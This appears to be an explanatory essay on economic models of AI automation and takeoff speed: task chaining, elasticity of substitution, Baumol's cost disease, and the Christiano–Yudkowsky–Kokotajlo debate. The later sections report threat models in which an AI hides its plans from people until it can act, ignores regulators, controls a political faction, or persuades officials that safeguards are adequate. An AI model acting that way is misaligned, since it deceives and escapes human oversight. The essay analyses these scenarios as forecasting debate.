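Most of the saving comes from the assumption that a long chain takes no longer to check than a short one. Demirer and colleagues note that chains would still be worthwhile if each extra task added a little checking time. But if the data scientist had to spend an hour checking each of the three tasks, the chain would take her 3.5 hours at 95 per cent reliability, and she would do better without it. A report based on the wrong data can look sound, so in some work checking only the final output won't be enough.

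Demirer and colleagues also differ from Trammell on why tasks are bundled into jobs. In their model, splitting work between people takes time because someone has to explain what has been done and what state the work is in. For example, a professor wipes the board herself during a lecture because calling in a cleaner would take longer, even though wiping it teaches her nothing about her subject. Jobs with many tasks are therefore weak evidence for Trammell's learning effect.

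### AI use in recorded workflows

To look for chains in practice, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which tasks AI can do, which it already does, and the order of the tasks. They took about 18,000 tasks from O*NET. Eloundou and colleagues had rated these in 2024 by whether access to a language model would at least halve the time each task took. Demirer and colleagues measured actual use with Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, to O*NET tasks. By these measures, 44 per cent of the tasks were exposed to AI, and people were using it for 13 per cent.

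O*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. They also used the Process Classification Framework, a catalogue of business processes such as procurement and order management. Practitioners had recorded its 13,482 activities in order, in 525 groups. The catalogue has no data on AI use, so the researchers gave each activity the labels of the O*NET task with the closest wording, if the match was close enough. Only 4 per cent of activities were labelled "done by AI".

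As the model predicts, tasks done by AI tended to cluster. The average run of consecutive tasks done by AI was 1.45 tasks long in O*NET and 1.16 in the Process Classification Framework, so most runs were a single task and long runs were rare. In both cases, the average was still higher than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random.

A task was also more likely to be done by AI if the task next to it was. Among similar tasks in different O*NET occupations, the probability was about 11 percentage points higher when AI did the neighbouring task on either side. The difference shrank to between 4 and 6 points when the researchers compared tasks within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity, which is still substantial compared with the overall average of 13 per cent. In these stricter comparisons, whether AI did tasks two places away made no detectable difference.

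The evidence on whole workflows is mixed. Among workflows in the Process Classification Framework with the same share of AI-exposed tasks, those with more scattered exposed tasks used AI less. A rise of one standard deviation in Demirer and colleagues' measure of scatter was associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of tasks done by AI. In O*NET, the corresponding figures were between 0.01 and 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest that the effect appears only where the order of work is well recorded. That is plausible, but the result then depends on the Process Classification Framework, which has the weaker data on AI use.

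The order supplied by GPT-5-mini is a particular problem for the result about neighbours because that result comes from O*NET alone. A language model asked for a sensible order may put similar tasks together, and people may use Claude for similar tasks whether or not they hand them over as a chain. The researchers got much the same results with ten other prompts, and their method recovered the order of processes whose real order was known to a substantial degree. These checks make it less likely that the order is arbitrary, but neighbouring tasks may still resemble each other. In the Process Classification Framework, two neighbouring activities with similar wording could even have taken their labels from the same O*NET task, which alone would create a run.

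The usage data also do not show whether anyone checked the work between tasks. The researchers count a task as done by AI whether Claude completed it or helped a person with it, so a run of three tasks may have involved three checks. They describe their findings as associations and do not claim that chaining caused them. The data come from one period, so they show where people use AI but not whether savings speed up once AI's reliability passes a threshold.

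### Different thresholds in different processes

In all three models, the value of automating a task depends on which other tasks machines already do. As a result, a firm may reorganise suddenly, or its output may stay flat until machines can do most of a cluster of tasks. None of the models implies a jump in national output, which would require many firms to reach this point at the same time.

Marginal Revolution's commentary on Trammell's example predicts that growth from AI will take off much more slowly than one might expect from the power of the models, and "then all at once". Trammell's account of how people learn supports the slow start, but the later surge would require something more, such as machines that learn quickly from one another's work.

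In the two-task example of Demirer and colleagues, firms that use the same AI can have different thresholds for chaining if their hard tasks differ in difficulty. With a difficulty of 11 for the hard task, chaining becomes worthwhile when α is about 0.92. The threshold would be about 0.85 if the difficulty were 5 and about 0.96 if it were 22. As the AI improved, the firm with the easiest work would reorganise first, and each firm's costs would begin to fall steeply at a different time.

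Demirer and colleagues also model the combined output of many such firms. Each firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, but firms differ in how well they can use AI. When the labour of supervising AI becomes cheaper relative to other work, more firms find it worthwhile to use AI. If the differences between firms follow a particular distribution, the economy as a whole behaves as if it could gradually substitute one kind of labour for the other, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. The researchers assume this distribution, so their result shows that national growth can be smooth even when changes inside firms are abrupt, but it does not show that growth must be smooth.

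The speed of AI progress also affects how closely the reorganisations follow one another. If α took ten years to rise from 0.85 to 0.96, firms with thresholds in that range would reorganise over a decade. If it took one year, they would all have reason to reorganise within that year, and the pace would depend on how quickly they could change the way they work.

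## Models of the whole economy

To estimate how automation affects GDP, economists often treat a country as a single production process with a very long list of tasks. How much output rises as machines take over more tasks depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on whether displaced workers can do the tasks that remain. Once machines do nine tenths of the tasks, the second factor alone can change the estimate tenfold.

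### The task model

The economist Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. People can do every task in it, and once somebody has found a way to automate a task, machines can do it instead. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper from 2017, give its simplest form, in which the amounts of the tasks multiply:

Y = A × X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂ × … × Xₙ^aₙ

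Y is output, each X is the amount of one task done, and A is productivity from other sources. The exponents a₁ to aₙ are the tasks' weights, which add up to 1. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas, and its elasticity of substitution is 1.

Automation speeds up growth in Zeira's model. If A, the model's productivity term, rises by 1 per cent a year, output per worker eventually grows by 1.5 per cent a year when machines do a third of the tasks, weighted by their importance in production, and by 10 per cent when they do nine tenths. The share of income that goes to the owners of machines also rises with automation. But Aghion and colleagues point out that US growth and the owners' share were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, even though automation continued throughout.

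Their solution was to make tasks harder to replace with one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build on the same approach. With n tasks, their formula for output is:

Y = Z × (a₁Y₁^r + a₂Y₂^r + … + aₙYₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Z is productivity from other sources, Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task done, and the a's are again the tasks' weights. This is a constant-elasticity model because σ is the same for every pair of tasks. Firms can use machines or people for each task, and they choose whichever costs less.

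For example, when σ is 0.5, r is −1. With two equally important tasks and Z equal to 1, output is then 1/(½/Y₁ + ½/Y₂). If the economy does one unit of each task, output is 1. If it does ten units of the second task and still one of the first, output is about 1.8. Output cannot exceed 2 while the economy does only one unit of the first task, however much it does of the second.

The same calculation with other values of σ gives very different results:

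| σ | Output with 10 times as much of one task | With 1,000 times as much | With no limit on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in their March 2026 paper, down from 0.5 in their January 2026 slides.

They also find that the switch from people to machines adds nothing to productivity by itself if machines improve gradually. Suppose people do a task for $100. Firms switch when a machine can do it for $100, so they save nothing at first. If the machine's cost then falls to $50 over the next ten years, they save money as it falls. In this model, the benefit of automation is that the task now depends on machines, which improve quickly, instead of people, who improve slowly.

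### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of GDP, while industries that improve slowly, including many services, grow as a share. Overall growth then depends more and more on the industries that are hardest to improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

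The constant-elasticity model produces the same pattern when σ is below 1. In the two-task example with σ at 0.5, each task starts with half of all spending. When the second task becomes ten times as plentiful, its price falls so far that its share of spending drops to 9 per cent, and output rises by 82 per cent. Another tenfold increase cuts its share to 1 per cent and raises output by 9 per cent, and a third raises output by 0.9 per cent.

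*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates the point with computers. A desktop computer gives each of us about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Although a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which one.

In Aghion and colleagues' model, the machines' share of income rises when machines take over more tasks and falls as machines become more plentiful. If these two effects roughly cancel out, the share can stay stable through a century of automation, as it did in the United States.

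### Making some tasks infinitely productive

Jones and Tonetti divide the model's tasks into two groups and ask how much GDP would rise if machines became infinitely productive at one group and nothing else changed.

Because r is negative when σ is below 1, an infinite amount raised to the power r is zero. The perfected tasks therefore drop out of the formula, and only the unchanged tasks limit output. Their weights are hard to observe, but under perfect competition a task's share of total cost equals its weight times (its amount ÷ total output)^r. Jones and Tonetti use this relationship to replace the weights with cost shares. If the perfected tasks had a cost share of s beforehand, then:

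new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent. The gain would be 0.7 per cent if σ is 0.25 and 6 per cent if it is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti's larger example is all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, they put the gain from perfecting cognitive work at about 18 per cent of GDP (the formula gives almost 19). With σ at 0.5, the gain is 50 per cent.

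These gains happen once. A 50 per cent rise spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, and then the extra growth would stop.

At a σ of 0.3, the assumption of infinite productivity hardly matters, because a tenfold increase in the amount of cognitive work gives nearly the same 19 per cent. It would be much more generous to assume that the people who used to do this work go on to do something else useful.

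### Moving people to the remaining tasks

Jones and Tonetti's formula holds the inputs to every other task fixed. Payments for cognitive work had made up a third of GDP, and once machines do that work at no cost, the people who did it become available for other work. The formula is correct if they do nothing else, but if they can move to the remaining tasks, the economy can do more of those tasks too.

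Suppose everything that the economy used for the perfected tasks is just as useful in the others. The inputs to the remaining tasks then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and so does the amount of each task. Multiplying the earlier gain by this factor adds 1 to the exponent:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.3, the gain from perfecting cognitive work is then 78 per cent instead of 19. Jones and Tonetti derive the same exponent in an appendix, where automation concentrates a fixed number of workers on fewer tasks.

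The true gain would probably lie in between. In the example, about half of the remaining two thirds of GDP pays people for other work, and the other half pays for capital such as machines and buildings. Former accountants might retrain as carers or electricians, but they cannot take the place of capital. If the cognitive workers can move only to work that people already do, and are as good at it as the people already there, the gain is about 48 per cent.

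The two exponents lead to very different results when machines do most of the tasks. The table below starts from an economy in which people do a large number of equally important tasks, output is 1, and σ is 0.3. Machines then become infinitely productive at some of the tasks. The figures are calculated from the two formulas and are not estimates by Jones and Tonetti.

| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay in their old tasks | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
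|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |

Both columns show late gains. Automating from 90 to 99 per cent of tasks raises output by the same factor as automating the first 90 per cent, because each step removes nine tenths of the tasks that people still did. But only the column for workers who stay put fits the claim that partial automation adds little. If automating the first 90 per cent took fifty years, output would grow by about 2 per cent a year if workers stay put and 6.8 per cent if they move. The faster growth would be easy to see in national statistics.

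With σ at 0, these formulas give the same results as the ten-task example with fixed proportions.

In slides from May 2026, Jones writes that making 17 of 20 links in a chain infinitely strong "can have modest effects". At a σ of 0.3, output rises to about 2.3 times its old level if the workers on those 17 links do no other work. The effect is not modest if they can strengthen the other three links, since output then rises about fifteenfold.

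Large gains from moving workers also require many machines. When people concentrate on a tenth of the tasks, they do ten times as much of each. If machines do ten times as much of each of the other tasks, output is 10, not 27. It reaches about 26 only when machines do a hundred times as much of each. Aghion and colleagues describe automation as adding to labour and depleting capital, because it concentrates workers on fewer tasks but spreads a given stock of machines over more tasks. A country with few machines could therefore gain little from being able to automate a task.

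### Tasks that can replace one another

None of these limits applies when σ is 1 or more. At exactly 1, as in Zeira's model, a task keeps the same share of spending however cheap it becomes, so every tenfold increase in its productivity raises output by the same percentage. If software is 2 per cent of GDP, a thousandfold increase in its productivity would raise GDP by 15 per cent, and a millionfold increase would raise it by 32 per cent. Infinite productivity in a single task, however minor, would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti see this as a reason to think σ is below 1.

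When σ is above 1, the economy can do without any particular task. As machines make some tasks cheaper, buyers use so much more of them that those tasks take a growing share of spending, and the tasks left to people matter less. In the two-task table, going from ten times to a thousand times as much of one task raises output about sixtyfold when σ is 2, compared with 10 per cent when σ is 0.5. Growth would therefore take off long before machines could do everything, as Christiano expected.

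The right σ can also depend on how finely a model divides up production, so a value taken from one level can be misleading at another. The tasks that make up a physiotherapy session may go together in nearly fixed proportions. But a patient who can't get an appointment might buy a better chair or take painkillers, so whole products can replace one another more easily than the tasks that produce them.

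### What happens to the last human tasks

With σ below 1, long-run growth depends on whether people always keep some of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some kinds of work for at least several decades, such as looking after an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, and running a kindergarten class.

Suppose people start out doing every task, then 95 per cent of the tasks are perfectly automated and people keep the other 5 per cent for ever. This multiplies output by 3.6 if workers stay in their original tasks and by about 72 if they all move to the 5 per cent. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a per cent a year.

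*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* argues that growth could still be very fast on the way there in models like Davidson's. The slowest-improving task sets the long-run rate of growth in these models, but partial automation can bring a temporary burst. Automating the 95 per cent over thirty years would make output grow by about 4 per cent a year if workers stayed put and 15 per cent if they moved.

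If machines take over every task within a finite time, output becomes proportional to the stock of machines, and machines can make more machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 per cent of its output and loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year. If each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, the capital stock grows by 3 per cent a year. If better technology raises that output to 80 cents, the stock grows by 11 per cent, and at $1.60 it grows by 27 per cent. Growth therefore speeds up as long as machines keep getting better.

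Human labour would no longer hold back such an economy, but other inputs might. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, predicts that the bottlenecks after about 2030 will mostly be things like energy. The formula for growth without people assumes that more investment can always buy more of every input production needs, including energy and land.

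People's share of the tasks could also shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. If that fraction is 2 per cent and σ is 0.3, output per person grows by about 2.9 per cent a year in the long run, which is an ordinary rate. People's share of the tasks falls from all of them to a tenth in about 115 years and to a hundredth in about 230. In Aghion and colleagues' example, people still end up with about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

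Near-complete automation does not necessarily bring a takeoff. The 720-fold increase in output in the table would be transformative over thirty years, but over 230 years it is a familiar rate of growth. Jones and Tonetti find that when machines also help produce new ideas, growth can either settle at a steady rate or explode as the share of tasks done by humans approaches zero.

Complementarity may make it less likely that people keep some tasks for ever. In *Data-Driven Automation*, doing a task produces data that helps machines learn it. When tasks are complements, the economy has to keep doing the ones that machines are bad at, so data about them keeps accumulating, and the economy in the model always moves towards full automation. When tasks can very easily be substituted for one another, the economy can concentrate on those for which it already has plenty of data, and people may keep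 the others.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a similar point about research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise the productivity of machines by the same proportion in every task. In practice, the high price of a bottleneck gives companies a strong incentive to focus on that task. Coey also objects that in the model, either machines or people do the whole of each task, although many people now share tasks with AI. If AI makes carers and electricians faster, output can grow more quickly even while people keep those jobs. Coey admits that these are only suggestions, because nobody can tell how much they would change the forecasts without building them into a model.

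### Growiec's model of partial and full automation

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models the change from needing people for one part of a task to not needing them at all. Each task has two parts, both essential. Within a part that machines can do, people and machines can easily replace each other. Machines can do only one of the parts under partial automation, and both under full automation.

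In a simple version with made-up numbers, the two parts are equally important, the σ between them is 0.5, and one machine does as much as one worker at any part it can do.

| Machines per worker | Output, partial automation | Workers' share of income | Output, full automation | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 5.5 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 99% | 50.5 | 1% |

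Under partial automation, workers become the bottleneck and receive nearly all the income, but output stops growing. Under full automation, output keeps rising with the number of machines, while workers' share of income falls towards zero.

Suppose the economy already has 100 machines per worker when machines become able to do the other part of the work. Output rises about 25-fold, because most of the machines had been adding almost nothing. A worker's pay falls from 1.96 to 0.5, its level when there was one machine per worker. If machines had become able to do the other part when there was only one per worker, output would not have changed. The size of the jump therefore depends on how many machines are already in place and whether they can switch to the new work.

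Such a jump could be large for AI, because the same computers can run a system on different kinds of office work. It would be smaller if the last part to be automated needed new equipment. For example, AI would need robots to care for patients, and factories would have to build those first.

Growiec gives Kodak and Borders as examples of partial automation overtaken by full automation. Kodak employed almost 145,300 people at its peak, whereas Instagram had a tiny staff when Facebook bought it in 2012 for more than a billion dollars. Borders, a chain of bookshops, automated its stock control and invoices and put its catalogue online, but lost out to Amazon. The examples show how a new way of providing a service can destroy an old one, but they are weaker evidence about full automation, because Amazon still employs people to pack and deliver books, and Instagram's users take the pictures themselves.

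Growiec also concludes that a shortage of human labour can stop growth only if there is always an essential task that is complementary to all the others and that machines can never fully do. Nonessential work of the kind Restrepo calls accessory would not be enough.

### How single processes add up

The discussion so far has treated the economy as a single process. How smoothly total output grows when many processes become fully automated in different years depends on how much each process relies on the others' products.

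Suppose an economy has 100 equally important processes, each fully automated except for one task that humans still do. When machines take over that task, the output of the process rises tenfold, which is the most its equipment and materials allow. Two processes become fully automated every year, so after fifty years total output is ten times what it was. The table shows how fast total output grows over those fifty years.

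| How the products combine | Growth in year 1 | Year 26 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 18% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| σ = 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 18% |
| σ = 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 104% |
| σ = 0.3, inputs move to where they are scarce | 2.3% | 3.9% | 12% |

When σ is 1, a hundred abrupt changes add up to steady growth. When products are strong complements and nothing can move between processes, growth stays very low for decades and output then doubles in the final year, even though the changes inside the processes are evenly spaced. This happens because the last two processes had been holding back the other 98. Letting workers, machines and materials move towards lagging processes removes most of this late surge.

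Changes that occur at different times therefore smooth total output only if products can replace one another fairly well or resources can move. Martinez's *Putty-Clay Automation* models an economy whose production units use technologies with different degrees of automation. Under certain conditions, their total output follows a smooth constant-elasticity formula, and the mix of technologies in use determines its σ. Demirer and colleagues find a similar result for firms that chain tasks.

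But a single missing AI ability, such as handling unfamiliar objects safely, might be holding back all 100 processes. One advance would then raise total output tenfold as soon as firms put it to use, whatever the value of σ. With σ at 1, the advance would double output even if it affected only 30 of the processes.

Jones and Tonetti's model leaves little room for many tasks to be automated at once. They order tasks from the easiest for machines, relative to people, to the hardest, and assume that difficulty rises smoothly, so machines take over tasks one after another as they improve. If many tasks required the same ability that machines lack, they would be almost equally difficult, and a small improvement in AI could automate all of them.

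Bayesian Investor expects something close to this. The post argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when learning one task began to help a system with others, and that robots able to do general work as well as a typical person will arrive around the end of this decade. AI would then outperform people at any of Jones and Tonetti's examples that growth requires. The post's evidence is mostly rapid progress on tests of cognitive work, and the post assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern.

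However, the jobs in Jones and Tonetti's examples may be hard to automate for different reasons. An electrician in a renovated building needs skilled hands and has to work out what is behind the walls. A kindergarten teacher needs the trust of parents and children, and the law may require an adult to be present. A general-purpose robot might be able to do the electrician's work years before it was allowed to run a class.

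Even with a shared breakthrough, processes would not all change at once, because some firms would have to buy robots, rebuild their premises or wait for regulators. If σ were 1 and ten of the 100 processes adopted the new ability each year, total output would grow by about 26 per cent a year for a decade. That is far faster than the world economy has ever grown, and it would be visible in the statistics from the first year.

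## What complementarity implies for takeoff

Writers who agree that tasks depend on one another have drawn opposite conclusions about takeoff. Those who expect backloaded value think growth will look ordinary and then surge, while Christiano thinks complementarity will make the surge more gradual. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Cowen (2025) starts from Baumol's cost disease, in which less productive sectors take up a growing share of the economy. Governments run or subsidise many of these sectors, and he doubts that those will adopt AI quickly or use it well.

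Cowen could be right about the next ten years even if value is backloaded, because slow sectors would hold growth down in either case. The disagreement is about what happens afterwards, which an argument about bottlenecks alone cannot settle. A commenter on Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical thoughts on AI* made this point, saying that the essay's argument gave a reason to expect less economic effect from AI but no reason to expect a sudden leap in its abilities.

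### AI as a perfect substitute for people

Growth can arrive late even without bottlenecks. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI part starts small, so it can grow quickly for years and hardly affect total output until it is about to overtake the rest.

A long comment below the post gives a numerical example. The commenter is almost certainly Christiano, since he recalls the odds he gave when he wrote about the output-doubling criterion. He assumes that AI output triples every year and that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI output plus human output.

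If human output stays at 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was 1.01, so the total rose 1.98-fold over those four years, just short of doubling. If human output instead grows at an ordinary 3 per cent a year, the total rises 2.2-fold over the four years and the takeoff counts as slow.

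Even this slow takeoff gives little warning. If human output stays constant, total output grows by 2 per cent in the first of the four years, by 7, 20 and 50 per cent in the next three, and then doubles in the fifth year.

The result also depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. The figures below are based on the assumption that human output grows by 3 per cent a year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Rise in total output over the previous four years |
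|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 194% | 3.1-fold |
| 3-fold | 97% | 2.2-fold |
| 4-fold | 49% | 1.7-fold |
| 10-fold | 12% | 1.3-fold |

The dividing line for a fast takeoff is about 3.2-fold growth a year. When Christiano wrote the comment, he thought AI's economic output was growing more than threefold. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40 to 50 per cent, up from 30 per cent when he first wrote about it, but most of that probability was on scenarios close to the line.

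### How complementarity could make takeoff slower

Christiano lists complementarity first among his reasons to expect a slower takeoff than this sum implies. People and AI produce more together than they would separately, so AI raises output before it can match people on its own. For example, a system that becomes unreliable after an hour's work may be useless as an independent programmer but valuable to a programmer who gives it one piece of the work at a time. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30 per cent chance that complementarity from this limit on task length alone would make takeoff clearly slow.

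The constant-elasticity formula supports him when σ is above 1. Suppose again that AI output triples every year and human output stays constant. With perfect substitutes, total output rises 1.98-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling. With a σ of 5 it rises 2.4-fold, and with a σ of 2 about fourfold. At a σ of 2, AI output could grow more than fivefold a year and takeoff would still count as slow.

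Backloading depends on a σ below 1. Human work then limits output, and AI can only raise output towards that limit, so a takeoff has to wait until machines can do that work too. Christiano and his opponents also use different baselines, so their findings can both be correct. He finds that complementarity makes value arrive earlier than it would if AI added only what it can produce by itself, while they find that it makes value arrive later than it would if each automated task added its full share.

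Another commenter in the same discussion thought Amdahl's law keeps complementarity low enough to ignore, and would otherwise have considered a slow takeoff likely. The law does keep productivity gains small while AI does little of the work. If AI does 30 per cent of a job, people can become at most 1.4 times as productive, compared with ten times at 90 per cent.

Amdahl's law therefore implies a sudden takeoff only if AI's share of the work jumps from low to nearly complete, or if the workers it frees cannot help with the remaining tasks. Suppose machines take over one task a year in the ten-task process with fixed proportions, and all the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. Output triples between year 4 and year 8, from 1.67 to 5 units an hour, and then doubles in year 9. Amdahl's law holds throughout, and the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test because output doubles over a four-year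 period before it first doubles in a single year.

Christiano also expected shortages of capital to slow takeoff. AI research needs computers and large experiments, so doubling research labour would not double research output. But he thought takeoff could come with less warning if companies used most of their AI to improve AI, a field where only a small minority of people work. Progress could then speed up once AI did as much work as millions of people, long before it matched the work of billions. There would be little sign of this in GDP beforehand, even if the wider economy had no bottlenecks.

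### Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden end

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, wrote a commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued online. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), they disagree about whether the economy will change dramatically before any such catastrophe. Yudkowsky's main forecast was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

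This forecast depends very little on task bottlenecks. Christiano had argued that by the time machines completely replaced people in a process, people would be contributing only a little to it. Yudkowsky called this "Not very relevant to my whole worldview", and added only that it poorly described how cars replaced horses or how computers came to play Go without human help.

Regulation matters much more to Yudkowsky's forecast. He argued that designing a vaccine took a day and getting permission to sell it took years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change nothing. He also thought regulation was the main obstacle to better aircraft, medical technology and housing. In his view, a company whose AI was about to end the world might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but everyone would die a few years before the car could be approved.

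A slow approval process is a bottleneck in the same sense as a six-year drug trial. In the standard case for backloading, output rises when machines learn to do the last step, but in Yudkowsky's account they never take over the regulator's job. Growth therefore stays ordinary until an AI is powerful enough to ignore regulators.

Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment left plenty of room for growth. Some governments might forbid AI from building things, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world rejects open borders despite the economic gains. This argument is weaker for factories than for migration, since a single large country that allowed AI to run its factories could export what they made.

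Yudkowsky also expected AI's abilities to jump, and this part of his forecast would hold even if regulators were lenient. He pointed out that a small change to an ape brain produced a species that could build nuclear plants, and he expected AI research to find a similarly general kind of intelligence. An AI that improves itself might resemble a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 more on average but grows if it leads to 1.001. Even smooth improvement can have a sudden effect. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, which would bring it to 73 after six years and 219 a year later.

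An AI's choices could make takeoff more abrupt. Yudkowsky thought that an AI would wait to act until it could hide all of its plans, because people would catch it if it could hide only 95 per cent of them. Evidence about partial automation has almost no bearing on such jumps.

Christiano forecast that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research, then double it again in perhaps six months and again in three. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the speed of research as a whole, including any real bottlenecks, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers always dominated. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities and then one day became willing, because unused ability would build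 up in the meantime.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a shared test when they discussed growth of 10 per cent in a year. Christiano thought world output was very likely to grow that fast before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if such growth clearly came from widespread AI, it would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, although Yudkowsky's own view did not rule out such growth.

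The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, written after the release of ChatGPT, discussed people who would not count ChatGPT as evidence for a slow takeoff because they had always expected government regulation to keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine. It proposed a separate term for a period when very strong AI tools exist but do not make everyone rich.

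### Kokotajlo's case against watching GDP

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, thinks there is a good chance that people will lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI years before economic growth speeds up. He calls the time when this happens the point of no return.

AI may not speed up growth and cause a point of no return at the same time, because the two depend on different abilities and would follow them after different delays. To raise economy-wide growth, AI may have to be cheaper than the people it replaces, and companies have to design products, test them and build factories. But a single system might be enough to control a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI might need even less influence to win if it only had to persuade people in power that existing safeguards were adequate.

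Kokotajlo also appeals to history. The industrial revolution is conventionally dated to 1760, and he dates the real rise in world growth to about 1850. But by 1700 European powers controlled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks others could no longer prevent European dominance. The example shows that growth statistics can miss a decisive change in power. It is less useful as a guide to speed, because the conquests took about two centuries and were obvious to everyone they affected. Kokotajlo says that Christiano objected to this precedent and that he took the objection seriously.

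In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, companies need several years to deploy new AI widely enough to affect world output. By the time they succeed, laboratories have built far more powerful systems, and annual growth rises from 3 per cent to 300 per cent without a period at around 30 per cent. Investors and governments would already have seen many profitable uses of weaker AI, so the takeoff need not surprise anyone, although it would be fast by the output-doubling criterion.

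He also describes the reverse case, in which a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought leads quickly to the point of no return but is too expensive to transform the economy. The takeoff then counts as slow under Christiano's criterion, even though people lost control early, because output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

In a later review of his post, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected growth to come first. Christiano argued that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Kokotajlo did not change his mind. Christiano's argument is plausible for software, but it applies less to work that requires new factories or official approval.

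Kokotajlo's argument against relying on GDP as a warning doesn't require tasks to be complements. It applies even if partial automation adds a lot to output, as long as deploying AI takes longer than building its successor.

### Ways around the missing step

Firms can often change a product so that it no longer needs the last unautomated task, rather than wait for machines to learn it. A freight company whose driverless trucks cannot handle city streets can put its depots beside the highway and have local drivers cover the last few miles. A bank that cannot automate a difficult conversation about a loan can offer simple loans that do not require one.

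Suppose the one worker left in the ten-task process makes one unit an hour, while machines alone could make 20 units an hour of a version that leaves out her task. If each simplified unit is worth 60 per cent as much as the full product, switching to it raises the firm's hourly output from 1 to 12, measured in full products. When machines later learn the tenth task, output rises from 12 to 20, an increase of 67 per cent instead of twentyfold. If the simplified version is worth less than 5 per cent as much as the full product, the firm has no use for it, and the entire increase from 1 to 20 comes when machines learn the last task.

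A simplified version of a product, such as a drug without testing or an aircraft without inspection, may well be worth very little if one bad step can ruin the whole, as in Kremer's O-ring model. In other cases, buyers want a human to be present, or the law requires it. Redesign therefore removes bottlenecks that come from how firms organize their work, but not those that come from buyers' needs or legal requirements.

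A new firm can organise itself from the start around what AI does well, while an established firm has staff, premises and habits suited to its present way of working. Even if an established firm sees no point in automating the first eight of ten tasks, a new firm may automate those eight and do without the other two.

Kokotajlo expects this competition to take time, because established institutions have already paid their fixed costs and may have raised high barriers to entry. Yudkowsky thinks newcomers usually need a way past regulators, and gives Bitcoin as an example. A slightly better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would have been illegal, so an inventor had to create something the authorities could not easily stop.

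Investors' behaviour could provide warning before any of these firms raised output. A reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* asked whether shares in Google and similar companies would rise as people anticipated profits from AI. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano expected that they would, and that soaring valuations would pay for trillions of dollars of research, chips and data centres. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar step in Tom Davidson's model, where impressive AI demonstrations convince investors to pay for larger training runs.

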